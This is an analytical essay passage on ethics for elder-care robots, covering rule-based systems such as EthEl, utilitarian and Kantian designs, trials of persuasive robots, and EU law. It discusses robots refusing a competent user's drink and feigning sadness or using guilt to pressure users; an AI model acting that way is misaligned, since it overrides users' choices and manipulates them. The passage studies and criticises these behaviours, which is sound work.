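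The approach still gives sensible results for pills. The Andersons tried it on Nao, a small humanoid robot, and designed a reminder system called EthEl. A doctor or nurse enters the greatest harm and benefit at stake and how many hours they take to occur. EthEl then adjusts the scores as time passes. In an illustrative scenario the Andersons wrote, a resident is busy talking and puts off a medication that would make him more comfortable. The robot accepts the delay. Later he is close to serious pain, so the robot reminds him again and explains why it can't accept another delay. When he still ignores it, the robot tells a nurse.

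### When the refusal is informed

The medication rule protects patients less than the earlier rule the Andersons found with MedEthEx. Hooker and Kim quote the earlier rule in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, their Kantian reply to the Andersons. Under that rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

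In one case used to train MedEthEx, a patient refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that is likely to kill him. Anderson and colleagues say the health care worker must accept the refusal, since the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body. But under the later rule, the robot would notify the overseer because the refusal leads to harm.

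The change comes from the scoring. In MedEthEx, following a patient's wishes scores +2 on autonomy if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if the worker doubts that it is. The later scale stops at +1, so it can't record how well the patient has thought about the decision, and the harm clause doesn't mention autonomy anyway. A notified nurse is still free to accept the refusal, which could be a defense of the later rule. But the rule would give the same result if the patient had already explained himself to the nurse and asked the robot to leave the matter alone.

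For harmful habits, the earlier rule is the better model. It resembles soft paternalism. For fully autonomous decisions, though, it is even stricter than Mill's view, which lets others keep trying to persuade the person.

How much the rule would protect Emma depends on what counts as fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues require that the patient understands the situation and is free of both outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain, irrational fears or values likely to change. The condition about values is very hard to meet, because hardly anyone's values are certain to stay the same. If Emma's craving also counts as an internal constraint, the rule has the same weakness as soft paternalism, because it lets the robot challenge her every evening.

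### One glass or the whole habit

A pill is due at a set time, and missing it usually has effects within hours or days. Emma's drinking harms her over years, so the Andersons' scores have the same problem as Sorell and Draper's threshold for major harm. The result depends on whether one counts the harm from a single glass or from the habit.

The medication rule was written for notifying, but a programmer could use the same thresholds to compare refusing a drink with fetching it. Suppose refusing scores −1 on both benefit and autonomy, since Emma loses a pleasant evening and her choice, and fetching scores +1 on both. One glass does so little harm that both actions' harm scores round to 0. The differences are 0 for harm and −2 for both benefit and autonomy, which satisfy none of the rule's clauses, so the robot fetches the whisky. It would do this every evening for ten years, because the harm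 from each glass rounds to 0 and the total therefore stays at 0.

If the programmer scores the habit instead, serving it causes harm, so fetching scores −1 for harm and refusing scores +1. The differences become (2, −2, −2), which meet the harm clause, so the robot refuses, even though Emma, the whisky and the evening are the same in both calculations.

Scoring the habit instead of a single glass also biases the comparison against Emma. Ten years of refusals would take far more control from her than one refusal, but the autonomy score was already at the end of its scale for a single glass. The scores therefore include the added harm of the habit but not the added loss of control.

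EthEl's clock would not help much. If a doctor entered ten years as the time until serious harm and the score rose steadily, it would reach half its maximum after five. If the robot refused at that score, it would bring the whisky for five years and then stop one evening, although that evening's glass was no more dangerous than the one before.

More precise numbers do not remove the problem either. In an invented example, a month of nightly whiskies gives Emma 90 points of pleasure and does 120 points of harm to her health, but skipping any one glass would prevent only 1 point of harm because the other 29 would do nearly all the damage anyway. Each glass seems worth fetching, since it brings 3 points of pleasure for 1 of harm. An act utilitarian could therefore approve all 30 drinks and still regret the month as a whole, which leaves her 30 points worse off.

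In GenEth, an ethicist could add a feature for how much Emma has drunk lately, which would distinguish her first whisky of the month from her thirtieth. The Andersons' later robot does something like this for inactivity. As Anderson, Anderson and Berenz describe it in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, the robot detects "persistent immobility", and preventing immobility is one of its seven duties. It can warn the person, which scores −1 on autonomy in their example, or notify someone else, which scores −2.

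Marie's robot could use this directly, but someone would have to decide how long she must sit still before her immobility counts as persistent. If the limit is an hour, the robot will warn her while the cat is asleep on her lap. If it is a week, the robot will leave her alone on most days but will have a much stronger reason to speak up when it does. Whoever sets the limit must again decide whether the robot should respond to a single act or to a habit, and the ethicists' judgements about pills don't help with that decision.

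Emma's drinking habit is a good reason for the robot to raise the subject, since no single glass would justify a serious talk about her liver. But when she orders a drink, she is deciding about that drink. If the robot treats every order as a request for ten years of drinking, she never gets to decide about a single evening. The drawback of treating each order separately is that the robot may help her harm herself slowly if the talks never persuade her.

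### A utilitarian alternative

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock argue that humans have one overriding duty, to bring about enough expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties as humans. HedonMed, the machine they imagine, would therefore look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one.

They consider whether a machine might have an extra duty always to defer to human judgement, but reject this because human judgement is prone to prejudice and bias. The rejection matters a great deal for Emma, because a duty to defer would require the robot to accept her word about her own evening.

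Lucas and Comstock say that HedonMed would at first give results similar to EthEl's, so it would presumably stay silent about the patient who loses a little comfort. But this agreement is weak evidence for either theory, because both machines would take their initial values from experts' judgements. As HedonMed gathered information, its results could diverge dramatically from EthEl's. They say EthEl never overrides a fully autonomous decision, whereas HedonMed would do so on the rare occasions when welfare required it. This reading of EthEl fits the rule from MedEthEx but not the later medication rule, under which harm is enough to justify overriding a decision.

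HedonMed's standard is hard to apply to Emma. Lucas and Comstock count an option as good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Refusing to fetch the whisky makes Emma unhappy tonight, while fetching it may make her unhappy later, so neither option clearly qualifies. They also say the right choices are those that no informed, reasonable person could reject. Emma is informed and rejects the refusal. Unless wanting whisky makes her unreasonable, this second standard supports fetching it, even if refusing would be better for her welfare.

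The machine would also need a lot of information. Misselhorn describes Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, another utilitarian design, which would track the user's pulse, blood pressure, heart rhythm and blood oxygen, and ask about risks such as smoking. These measurements could help the robot recognise a heart attack early and call for help, but it could learn little from them about what a quiet drink is worth to Emma. Misselhorn also objects that the design ignores privacy.

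When HedonMed lacked time or information, it would fall back on rules of thumb. Lucas and Comstock illustrate this with a hospice patient who can't decide whether to take morphine. Two rules might help, that nobody need suffer unnecessary pain and that one should take the medicine the doctor prescribes, and both favour the morphine. For Emma, a rule about following doctors' advice would favour refusing, while a rule about letting adults run their own evenings would favour fetching. A robot will rarely have complete information about her life, so its behaviour would mostly depend on which rules its makers had installed.

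Lucas and Comstock add that doctors would stop using HedonMed if few could agree with its recommendations, so it must take their reactions into account. This is realistic, but it gives the doctors, whose advice Emma is ignoring, a second influence on the result. A machine meant to serve her welfare should give her reactions at least as much weight as theirs.

### A Kantian alternative in modal logic

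The Andersons think it would be unwise to let machines operate in any area where ethicists can't agree on how the machines should act. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) expect agreement to be common, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Ethicists may agree about pill reminders, but they disagree about Emma's whisky, and her robot can't avoid the question, because it will either bring the glass or not. Hooker and Kim make the more general objection that not making a choice is itself a choice.

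They also distrust the ethicists' intuitions. They cite research showing that irrelevant details can influence moral judgements, and argue that professional ethicists do no better than other people. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect because, as they admit in a note, the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave as they say people should, not how good their intuitions are.

Hooker and Kim's own system starts from the idea that people act for reasons. They call a reason an action plan. It has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which is easy to program. They treat the programmer as the one who acts, so the robot's rules must be ones she can ethically give it. A plan has to pass three tests.

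1. Generalisation: the programmer can rationally believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. A thief who takes a watch because he can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone did so, the shop would lock its watches away.
2. Joint autonomy: the plan does not interfere with other people's action plans.
3. Utility: the programmer can rationally believe that no other available action that passes the first two tests would do more good.

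Hooker and Kim write these tests in modal logic, which has symbols for what must or may be the case. Suppose the programmer's plan is to do A₁ under conditions C₁, and the user's plan is to do A₂ under conditions C₂. The programmer violates the user's autonomy if

□P(C₁ ∧ C₂) ∧ □(A₁ ↪ ¬A₂)

Here □ means that the programmer would be irrational not to believe what follows, P means "it is physically possible that", ∧ means "and", and ↪ ¬ means "interferes with". In words, she must believe that both sets of conditions could hold at once and that her action would interfere with the user's.

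Their example resembles Mill's bridge. Suppose you plan to cross the street if no cars are coming. I interfere with your plan if I pull you back from an empty street, but not if I pull you back because a car is coming that you haven't noticed. You planned to cross only if no cars were coming, and that condition can't hold when one is.

Hooker and Kim disagree with the Andersons about the patient who loses a little comfort. Notifying the overseer doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. The patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but that preference is not an action plan. Hooker and Kim also assume that notifying does slightly more good, so under their tests the robot should notify the overseer, while under the Andersons' rule it stays silent.

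They then change the case so that a patient who refuses medication loses some privileges. Notifying now interferes with the patient's plan to use those privileges, unless the patient has given informed consent. The permissible rule is that the robot notifies if the patient has consented and hasn't taken the medication. Staff should make sure the patient understands what may happen, preferably by talking about it rather than handing over papers to sign. The patient must also have realistic alternatives to consenting.

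This is a better account of consent than a score of +1 or −1, but the first verdict is doubtful. Marie tells her nurse that she is moving around more. If the robot reports otherwise, she can still say the same words, but the nurse will no longer believe her. The robot therefore interferes with her plan if she means to keep the nurse from knowing, but not if she means only to say those words. Hooker and Kim say they leave people to judge only matters of fact, but they don't define "interference", and the choice between these two descriptions of her plan is not simply factual.

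The same thing happens with Emma's whisky. If the robot is her only means of getting a drink, its refusal interferes with a plan to have one tonight, but not with a plan to drink whatever the robot brings. The formula gives a definite answer once someone has chosen how to describe her plan, but choosing a description means taking a side in the old disagreement about whether refusing to help counts as interference.

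Habits pose a more serious problem for the joint autonomy test, because people often act on them without a clear reason. Hooker and Kim say that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent rationale does not violate autonomy, even if the person simply hasn't formulated one. Emma may order whisky at six because she always does. If she can explain what the drink means to her, the test protects her, but if she only shrugs, it may not. Competent adults shouldn't have to justify ordinary choices to a machine to keep it from interfering.

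They also assume that once someone has consented to interference under certain conditions, the person's later rational plans will allow for it. When Emma reverses her noon instruction at nine, her new plan conflicts with her earlier consent, so the formula does not protect the new plan. To follow her current decision, the rule would have to require that her consent still stands, not just that she once gave it.

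Their most useful requirement for a robot's makers is that an action plan must be as general as the reasons behind it. They imagine an ambulance driver who turns on his siren because he is late to meet his boss. If he would do the same when late to collect his children, his real reason is only that he wants to be on time. Similarly, a maker who stops the robot from bringing whisky because whisky slowly damages health must explain why the robot still brings burgers. If the maker can't, either the rule should cover burgers too or slow damage to health is not the real reason.

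### Learning one person's values

Misselhorn agrees with Hooker and Kim that the Andersons rely too much on experts, but she wants the person receiving care to take the experts' place. Reasonable people who have considered the same evidence can still weigh values differently, so she thinks they have a right to make their own moral decisions, especially those that mainly affect themselves. She considers it paternalistic for experts alone to set the weights. The Andersons later gave some influence to public opinion, but this only adds the majority's view to the experts'.

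She proposes a "moral avatar", a system that learns how its user ranks values. Its designers would use interviews and focus groups to find out which values, such as health, privacy and autonomy, matter to people in care. The system would then ask each user to choose between options in everyday scenarios, work out a ranking from the answers and apply it to new situations. It would keep adjusting the ranking, and the user could overrule it at any time.

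Misselhorn does not give a formula, but a simple one shows the difference this could make. Suppose the system multiplies the differences for benefit and autonomy by how much the user cares about each, so that no expert has to decide whose priorities are right. For the refusal that slightly reduces comfort, these differences are 2 and −2. If a user cares twice as much about comfort as about autonomy, the total is 4 − 2 = 2 and the robot notifies. If another user refuses the same pill but has the opposite priorities, the total is 2 − 4 = −2 and the robot stays silent.

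One of her scenarios, which is close to Marie's situation, concerns how often and how obtrusively a robot should intervene when someone isn't moving. People who worry about their health might welcome frequent prompts, while people who care more about autonomy might find them annoying. Marie could choose fewer reminders about the stool and keep the ones about antibiotics. This is the most promising design for reminders and reports, because people differ in what they want and the robot often has to act before anyone can ask them.

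Refusals are harder to handle this way. Emma may rank health above pleasure when she answers the scenarios in the morning and still want a whisky that night. If the system also learns from her evening orders, it could take each glass as evidence that she values drinking more. Her answers and her orders would lead the robot to behave differently, so the designers would have to decide which to use.

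Emma's right to overrule the system limits the damage. If the robot withholds the whisky because of her morning answers, she can tell it that it has misjudged her and get her drink, so the refusal works like a brief check. Without that right, the avatar would be an expert on Emma that she couldn't correct, which seems worse than being overruled by an ordinary expert.

Misselhorn limits her proposal to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired and can still make basic decisions about their lives. Even for them, designers would choose which values the system can recognise and which scenarios it presents. A system that asks many questions about falls and none about enjoyment would build a profile that covers the user's concerns about falling but omits what they enjoy.

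### Advice and ordinary language

A machine can also use such rules to advise a person instead of acting on them itself. Anderson and colleagues started with an adviser partly because a human user can supply information the program lacks and make the difficult decisions. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, presents an algorithm from the Technical University of Munich that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. Advice works when a nurse has time to read it and talk to the patient, but Emma's robot has to respond when she orders a drink and nobody else is in the house.

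The designs described so far give the machine moral information as scores, formulas or rankings. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text, can instead take an instruction in ordinary sentences and apply it to situations that nobody has scored. It could also ask Emma what she means, which the medication rule cannot do.

But an instruction such as "respect the user's choices unless the harm is serious" does not specify whether "harm" means the harm from one glass or from ten years of drinking, whether a refusal counts as interference, or whether Emma's morning answers matter more than her evening order. If the makers leave these questions open, the model's response may vary from one evening to the next depending on how she words her request. The Andersons' rule has an advantage here, because anyone who disagrees with a result can find the clause that produced it and trace that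 clause to the cases behind it.

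## Does robotic persuasion change habits, and when is it manipulation?

Honest persuasion passes all four tests for an override, and Mill and Kant both preferred it to force. But a robot that argues with Marie about walking takes her attention and some of her patience, so it is worth having only if it achieves something. In trials, robots have kept people engaged and got them to carry out small requests. There is much less evidence that robots change habits, and one of their more effective appeals is also one of the hardest to defend.

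### Coaches for dieters

Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues, in *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, describe robotic coaches as personalised systems that monitor what people do and give them timely health advice. They say numerous studies have found benefits for older people's quality of life and independence. But their 2024 review examines the ethical issues raised in 25 publications and does not measure how well the coaching works, so evidence of that has to come from individual trials.

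Kidd and Breazeal (2008), in *Robots at Home*, tested a weight-loss coach called Autom, a countertop robot with a touch screen and a moving head and eyes. Once or twice a day, it spent about five minutes asking a dieter what they had eaten and how much they had exercised, giving advice and making small talk. The 45 participants were 18 to 72 years old, with an average age of 50. A third got Autom, a third got a computer with the same software and touch screen but no face or voice, and a third got a paper log. The study lasted four weeks, with an optional two more.

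People kept records with the robot, Autom, for 50.6 days on average, compared with 36.2 days with the computer and 26.7 with the paper log. The robot's average was so long because some people kept using it after the six weeks were over. People also felt a closer alliance with the robot. But the three groups lost similar amounts of weight, at 2.2% of body weight with the robot, 2.0% with the computer and 2.4% with the paper log.

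Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this because they thought longer use would affect weight only after much more time. They may be right, but a six-week study can't show it. One person in the robot group gained 10 pounds, and without that person the group's average loss rises to 3.2%, which is still not significantly different from the other groups. The statistics also imply that the analysis included only about 33 of the 45 participants. This is a serious weakness in a study of persistence, because the missing participants may be the ones who gave up.

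Other researchers have used robots for motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor asks questions that lead people to state their own reasons for changing. The method is attractive for a robot because the reasons come from the person. In *Experiences of a Motivational Interview Delivered by a Robot*, Galvão Gomes da Silva, Kavanagh and colleagues (2018) programmed the child-sized robot NAO to hold such an interview about exercise. They studied how participants experienced the conversation, not how much they exercised afterwards.

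Robinson, Connolly and colleagues (2020) did test behaviour in *Social robots as treatment agents*. They randomly assigned 26 adults to start a robot-led programme for cutting down on high-calorie snacks either immediately or four weeks later. According to Monash Lens' *Diet and weight loss*, participants halved their snacking episodes and lost 4.4 kilograms on average. Robinson works at the university that publishes Monash Lens, so the university has an interest in presenting the trial well.

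These results look far better than Autom's, but this trial made an easier comparison, with people who were waiting for the programme and got no help. It can show that the programme was better than waiting, but not that the robot was better than an app that asked the same questions. When Kidd and Breazeal made that kind of comparison, the robot's advantage in weight loss disappeared. This trial also had only 26 participants, so a few people who lost a lot of weight could have raised the average loss considerably.

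A human coach may help people lose more weight than technology alone. Northwestern University's *Tech Can't Replace Human Coaches in Obesity Treatment* (2024) describes a trial that didn't involve robots. Some people started with technology alone, and others also had a coach. Those without a coach were less likely to lose at least 5% of their weight. After two weeks the researchers gave extra help to anyone who was doing poorly, but the gap remained at six months. If this applies to robots, Jack would do better with a dietitian who uses the robot's records than with the robot alone.

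### Getting people out of their chairs

A single action is easier to influence than a diet. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025) studied 135 people with an average age of about 25. Each participant sat on a sofa and played a guessing game for ten minutes with Misty, a small robot with big eyes and a childlike voice. An experimenter secretly controlled Misty from another room. After the game, Misty announced a five-minute break and urged the participant to stand up and walk around. It gave half of the participants health reasons, such as that active breaks improve physical health. It told the others, with a slightly concerned look, that it would be happy if they got up.

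Nearly everyone in both groups stood up. Those who heard about Misty's happiness stayed active for an average of 207 of the 307 seconds recorded, compared with 164 seconds for those who heard health reasons. In the first group, 25 of 68 people stayed active for the whole break, compared with 12 of 67 in the second. The difference in active time was statistically significant but fairly small. Misty tried to persuade everyone, so the experiment can't show how many people would have stood up anyway after ten minutes on a sofa.

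Both appeals had lost some of their effect a week later, when 66 of the participants had a second session. Active time fell from 223 to 165 seconds in the group that heard about Misty's happiness, and from 174 to 115 seconds in the other. The number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18. Xu and colleagues suggest that the novelty had worn off, or that people felt less need to be polite to a robot they already knew. Marie's robot asks her several times a day, so we can't expect its requests to stay as effective as those made at a first meeting.

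A healthy 25-year-old on a sofa is also not much like Marie, for whom walking is uncomfortable and a fall could be serious. *Usability of Videoconferencing for Physical Exercise Interventions in Older Adults* summarises a 2024 pilot by Robin and colleagues with 21 people closer to her age, who were 83.5 on average. An occupational therapist, not the robot, did the coaching, appearing by video on a mobile robot to lead hour-long exercise sessions twice a week for four to six weeks. Seventeen people stayed in the programme, and the adherence rate was 58%, but participants rated its usability at only 55 out of 100.

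Several newer trials enrolled older people or patients but were mainly about something other than a harmful habit.

- Lim and Oh (2025), in *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, studied 66 people with dementia. Half of them had 12 sessions with a robot over six weeks, and their cognitive scores rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.1 in the group that received usual care.
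- *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* reports a four-week trial with older people in Japan. Human operators wrote the robot's replies to what participants told it.
- Chubinidze, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support*, gave a robot called Purrble to adults waiting for treatment. They mainly measured how well participants could regulate their emotions, although motivation to change was a secondary outcome.

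The figures for medication are more encouraging. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Medication Management for Older Adults* cites a study in which a personalised alert system raised adherence by 28% over six months. In other studies, missed doses fell by up to 31%. The tools reviewed include smart pill dispensers, spoken reminders and prompts that respond to behaviour. They most obviously help people who mean to take their pills but forget, so the results support Marie's antibiotic reminders but not the ones about the stool.

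None of these trials was about alcohol or tobacco. A robot that can get students off a sofa for three minutes may have no effect on Emma, who has been drinking for years and has already heard her doctor's advice. So these trials don't give a utilitarian good reason to expect large health gains from a robot's arguments.

### When people push back

People who feel that someone is threatening their freedom often resist, sometimes by doing the opposite of what that person wants. Psychologists call this reactance. It could make a robot's advice counterproductive, because Marie might stay in her chair partly to show that she can.

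Some wordings seem to provoke more reactance than others. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people watched videos of a robot that encouraged them to be more active. Appeals such as "I will like you more if you can be more physically active" caused stronger reactance than health advice. Viewers also found these appeals less appropriate and were less likely to say they intended to move more.

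In the live experiment, though, people who heard about Misty's happiness felt hardly more threatened than people who heard health reasons (averages of 2.56 and 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 7). Xu and colleagues point out that the video viewers had compared several appeals, had never met the robot and had only imagined sitting down. The wording may matter too. A robot that says it would be happy to see someone walk isn't making its affection conditional on obedience, as it would be if it promised to like them more for exercising.

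A sociable manner may also make people more tolerant of commands. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), which is about how chatbots give feedback, cites a 2017 robot experiment whose title says that "social cues diminish reactance to high controlling language". This is useful to a designer but not obviously good for Marie. If a friendly manner makes her mind an order less, she may also be slower to notice that she is being given one.

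In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), four-legged animated characters tried to influence people in tasks about rubbish, feeding and smartphone use. The simplest version only barked. Average reactance was between 1.81 and 2.88 out of 7 in every condition, and no persuasive behaviour caused significantly more of it than the others. People may have felt little pressure because the characters were animals.

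These low scores come from short encounters in which little was at stake. Participants can get away from the robot by leaving the laboratory, but Marie's robot is in her home. Xu and colleagues also mention a study in which a conversational agent kept giving the same advice until people became bored, annoyed and less motivated. Reactance should also be stronger when the freedom matters more to the person. Emma would probably resent a lecture about her evening whisky more than a student resents a request to stretch his legs.

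A low score doesn't show that an appeal is acceptable, either. Xu and colleagues found those low averages on a scale that included a question about whether the robot had tried to manipulate the participants. But people often don't notice successful manipulation. These participants thought the study was about their physiology and didn't know that someone in the next room was operating Misty.

### Robots that nudge

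A robot can also influence people without arguing. In 2016 the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin asked whether companion robots should nudge their owners to treat other people more justly, with John Rawls's principles of justice as a guide. They pointed out that designers already use technology to influence behaviour, but that this common practice may or may not be ethical.

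One objection is that someone has to decide which behaviour is better. Rawls's principles are controversial, and an owner might reject them. Marie and her nurse would also disagree about how much health matters compared with a comfortable afternoon, even though health seems a safer goal.

Whether nudging is manipulation also depends on what counts as a nudge. When the engineering association IEEE began work on a standard for ethically driven nudging, it defined nudges broadly enough to include hidden manipulation. A narrower definition includes only influence that keeps every option easy to take. Under that definition, the robot nudges Marie if it lists a walk first among her options for the afternoon. It does more than nudge if it leaves her water by the window so that she has to walk there, because she would go thirsty if she stayed in her chair.

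Even a true nudge, unlike an argument, gives the person nothing to reply to. If the robot tells Marie that walking helps her ulcers, she can say that it hurts, but if it puts the walk at the top of a list, she may never realise that the order was meant to influence her. A canteen that puts the salads first influences its customers in the same way, but it uses the same layout for everyone, while a robot can learn what works on one person.

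In *Should my robot know what's best for me?*, Fronemann, Pollmann and Loh (2021) imagine such a robot. Their fictional user, Frank, is an 82-year-old widower who is becoming forgetful. His daughter suggested that he buy a companion robot called NIKA, which proposes quiz games to exercise his mind. After each proposal, NIKA records the time, Frank's mood, how active he was, which appeal it used and whether he agreed to play. It has learned from these records that he isn't a morning person, so it asks him in the afternoon.

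Asking at a convenient time is considerate. But if Frank agrees most often when he is lonely or too tired to argue, the same method could lead the robot to ask him then. This could happen without anyone programming the robot to take advantage of him, because every game counts as a success. To avoid this, a maker could leave mood out of the data that determine when the robot asks, or also count a clear "no" that ends the conversation as a good result.

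Frank should also be able to find out why NIKA asks when it does, and to change the timing. Fronemann and colleagues recommend making the robot's reasoning visible for this purpose. Palmier and colleagues list "a new source of authority" among the risks of robotic coaching, and recommend asking users repeatedly for consent. Both measures would help with nudges, because a nudge is easier to ignore when the person knows who chose it and can switch it off.

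### Sadness, guilt and attachment

When Frank says no to the quiz, NIKA first gives him reasons to play. When these don't work, it acts sad and disappointed. Fronemann and colleagues call this emotional blackmail and count it as manipulation, along with guilt trips and peer pressure.

They ask how strong the pressure is and how closely it matches preferences the person has explicitly stated. If Frank has said he wants to keep his mind active, NIKA may remind him of that and argue a little, even when he doesn't feel like playing. The display of sadness is too strong even if it serves his own goal. He also can't recognise it as a technique and may believe the robot is sad. Leineweber and colleagues report that some authors consider the risk of deception especially high when a robot looks like a person or an animal and the user has dementia.

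In the revised version of the story, NIKA leaves Frank alone and tries again later. If he keeps refusing, it asks whether he actually enjoys the quiz. This is much better than showing sadness, because his refusals may mean that the plan is wrong. Fronemann and colleagues add that in severe cases the robot should inform a trusted third party rather than manipulate him. Doing the same to Marie would also wrong her, unless she had agreed to such reports.

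By these standards, Misty's claim that it would be happy if people stood up is wrong. Misty does not feel happiness, and Xu and colleagues think its childlike appearance may have made people want to look after it. The participants rated the appeal as socially appropriate, and they may have known how robots work and only been playing along, as adults do with a puppet. But playing along for five minutes in a laboratory is different from living with a machine that always seems to need something.

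One test for manipulation is whether an appeal would still work if the robot explained how it was supposed to work. Marie has just as much reason to walk after learning that the robot mentioned her ulcers to get her to walk. But suppose it said, "I have no feelings, but people walk further when I claim to be sad." If the appeal then stopped working, it must have depended on a false belief or an impulse she wouldn't endorse.

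The test isn't sufficient, because true statements can also put unfair pressure on people. Marie's daughter may be worried about her, and the robot could mention this once if the daughter asked it to. If it brings up the daughter every time Marie sits down, it is using guilt to wear her down, even though each sentence is true and she knows what it is doing. Appeals to urgency depend more on the facts. An antibiotic that was due an hour ago is a good reason to interrupt her, but a walk she could take just as well at four o'clock is not, and the robot shouldn't pretend that she has to go now.

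Attachment may also make honest advice more effective. Among people who heard health reasons from Misty, each extra point on a seven-point attachment scale was associated with about 35 more seconds of activity. There was no such link among those who were told they would make the robot happy. Xu and colleagues did not assign people to be more or less attached, so attachment may not have caused the difference. If it did, a robot that people like could persuade them with health reasons and wouldn't need to appeal to its own happiness.

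But this gives makers a reason to encourage attachment, which a robot can also monitor. Autom asked its users two questions a day about how well they were working together. When their answers got worse over several days, it started talking about the relationship. This is reasonable if it leads the robot to ask whether its advice is welcome and to stop if it isn't. If the robot repairs the relationship only so that its next request will succeed, it is using the user's affection to get compliance.

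Some people might enjoy a dramatic robot. If Marie knew the sadness was an act and chose it because it made her laugh and got her moving, she would be using the robot's act on herself, much as other people use an annoying alarm clock. Fronemann and colleagues want designers to be cautious about all strong emotional displays because people differ in how well they understand robots. That is a good reason to leave the setting off by default and keep it away from people who may mistake it for real feeling, but not to forbid it to everyone.

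### The same prompt, worded well and badly

In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) analyse the design of a chatbot for people recovering at home from a stroke. They propose six principles for its prompts and illustrate each with one acceptable and one manipulative wording. The table paraphrases their examples as things a robot might say to Jack.

| Principle | Acceptable | Manipulative |
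|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | Would he like to do his hand exercises now or later? | If he doesn't start now, his recovery will fail. |
| Be transparent | His rehabilitation plan has hand exercises for today. | He should do his exercises now (with no explanation). |
| Be truthful | Filling in today's questionnaire will help track his recovery. | 90% of patients like him never skip their exercises (an invented figure). |
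| Be proportionate | His medication supports his recovery. | With his medication he will never have another stroke. |
| Consider vulnerability | If he is tired, he could do a shorter session. | If he skips his exercises, he is failing his family. |
| Follow the user's goals | He set a goal of walking every day. Does he want to go now? | He should be walking 10,000 steps a day, so he should get going. |

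The invented statistic, the false promise and the remark about Jack's family are clearly manipulative. The threat that his recovery will fail creates false urgency, since one late session won't ruin it. Some other items in the last column don't bypass his reasoning. An order without an explanation is rude, and 10,000 steps may be the wrong target, but in both cases he can see what the robot wants and refuse.

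One of the acceptable wordings is still flawed, because asking Jack whether he wants to exercise now or later assumes he will exercise today. Salespeople use the same trick when they ask which of two models a customer prefers. The robot could fix this by adding "or not today". Having that option matters more for Jack's lunch than for his hand exercises, because he has agreed to a rehabilitation plan but may never have agreed to a diet.

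The principles would let a robot speak firmly about Emma's drinking. It could say that her doctor advised her to stop, that her condition may get worse if she doesn't, and that it can help her cut down if she wants. It shouldn't tell her that this glass will kill her or that her family would be ashamed of her, or wait until she is crying to bring up the subject.

### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maker need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour.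 A robot that taught itself to approach lonely people could therefore be illegal even if its makers did not expect it to do so.

Marsfeldt and colleagues conclude that reminders, encouragement and personalised suggestions are generally allowed if they follow the six principles. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban likewise distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy. A good purpose makes a motivational chatbot easier to defend, but Marsfeldt and colleagues warn that it isn't enough on its own to justify it.

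They present the manipulative wordings as grounds for exclusion under the Act, but this reading seems too strict for most of the wordings. Telling Jack to do his hand exercises without explaining why is very unlikely to cause him significant harm. The same is true of a robot pretending to be sad so that Marie will take a short walk, unless she falls. Much manipulation for people's own good is probably legal for this reason, however wrong it may be. But if a robot used guilt to make Emma stop drinking overnight and she was physically dependent on alcohol, the withdrawal could be dangerous enough to count as significant harm.

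According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, a chatbot that follows only fixed if-then rules does not count as AI under the Act, even if it is a medical device. A robot that always plays a sad sound when its owner says no would therefore escape the ban, while a language model that produced the same sound would not, even though the owner might not be able to tell them apart. Other laws could still apply. For example, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans hidden or misleading commercial influence, so a robot could not legally steer Jack in secret towards a meal company that paid its maker.

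A coach may also count as a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, depending on its intended purpose. General advice to take a daily walk usually falls outside the regulation, but the same advice may count as therapy if the maker intends it to help people recover from strokes. If Jack asks whether he can drink wine with his stroke medication, the robot has to apply medical knowledge to his treatment. Marsfeldt and colleagues say that systems built to answer such questions generally belong in Class IIa or higher, which requires clinical evidence and an outside review. The AI Act then treats them as high-risk and requires human oversight.

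These rules could push makers towards vaguer advice, because a robot that only says "drinking less is good for you" is cheaper to bring to market than one that can tell Jack how wine interacts with his pills. Yet the specific answer would better help him decide, since he has mostly heard the vague one before.

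## Whose instructions should the robot follow?

When Emma's robot discourages her from drinking, it may be following her own request, her doctor's prescription, the wishes of a relative who bought it, a care home's rules or a default its maker chose. The advice might be honest and worded the same way in each case, but the people behind it don't all have the same right to interfere with her drinking, and some may have none.

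### Who can give the robot this job?

The clearest case is when Emma herself asks the robot to speak up after her second drink. The robot is then carrying out her plan, and she can tell it to stop.

A doctor knows things that Emma doesn't, but patients may decline a prescription. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, consider a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. His doctor may have told the robot to contact her if he drinks heavily, because heavy drinking would suggest depression or interact dangerously with his medication. In that case, they say, the robot should contact her and not bring the wine.

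The doctor's two reasons call for different responses. The patient may not know about the danger with his medication, so the robot should warn him before it brings the glass. Depression might affect his capacity to decide, so somebody should talk to him. But if he has capacity and understands the warning, neither reason gives his doctor the power to decide for him.

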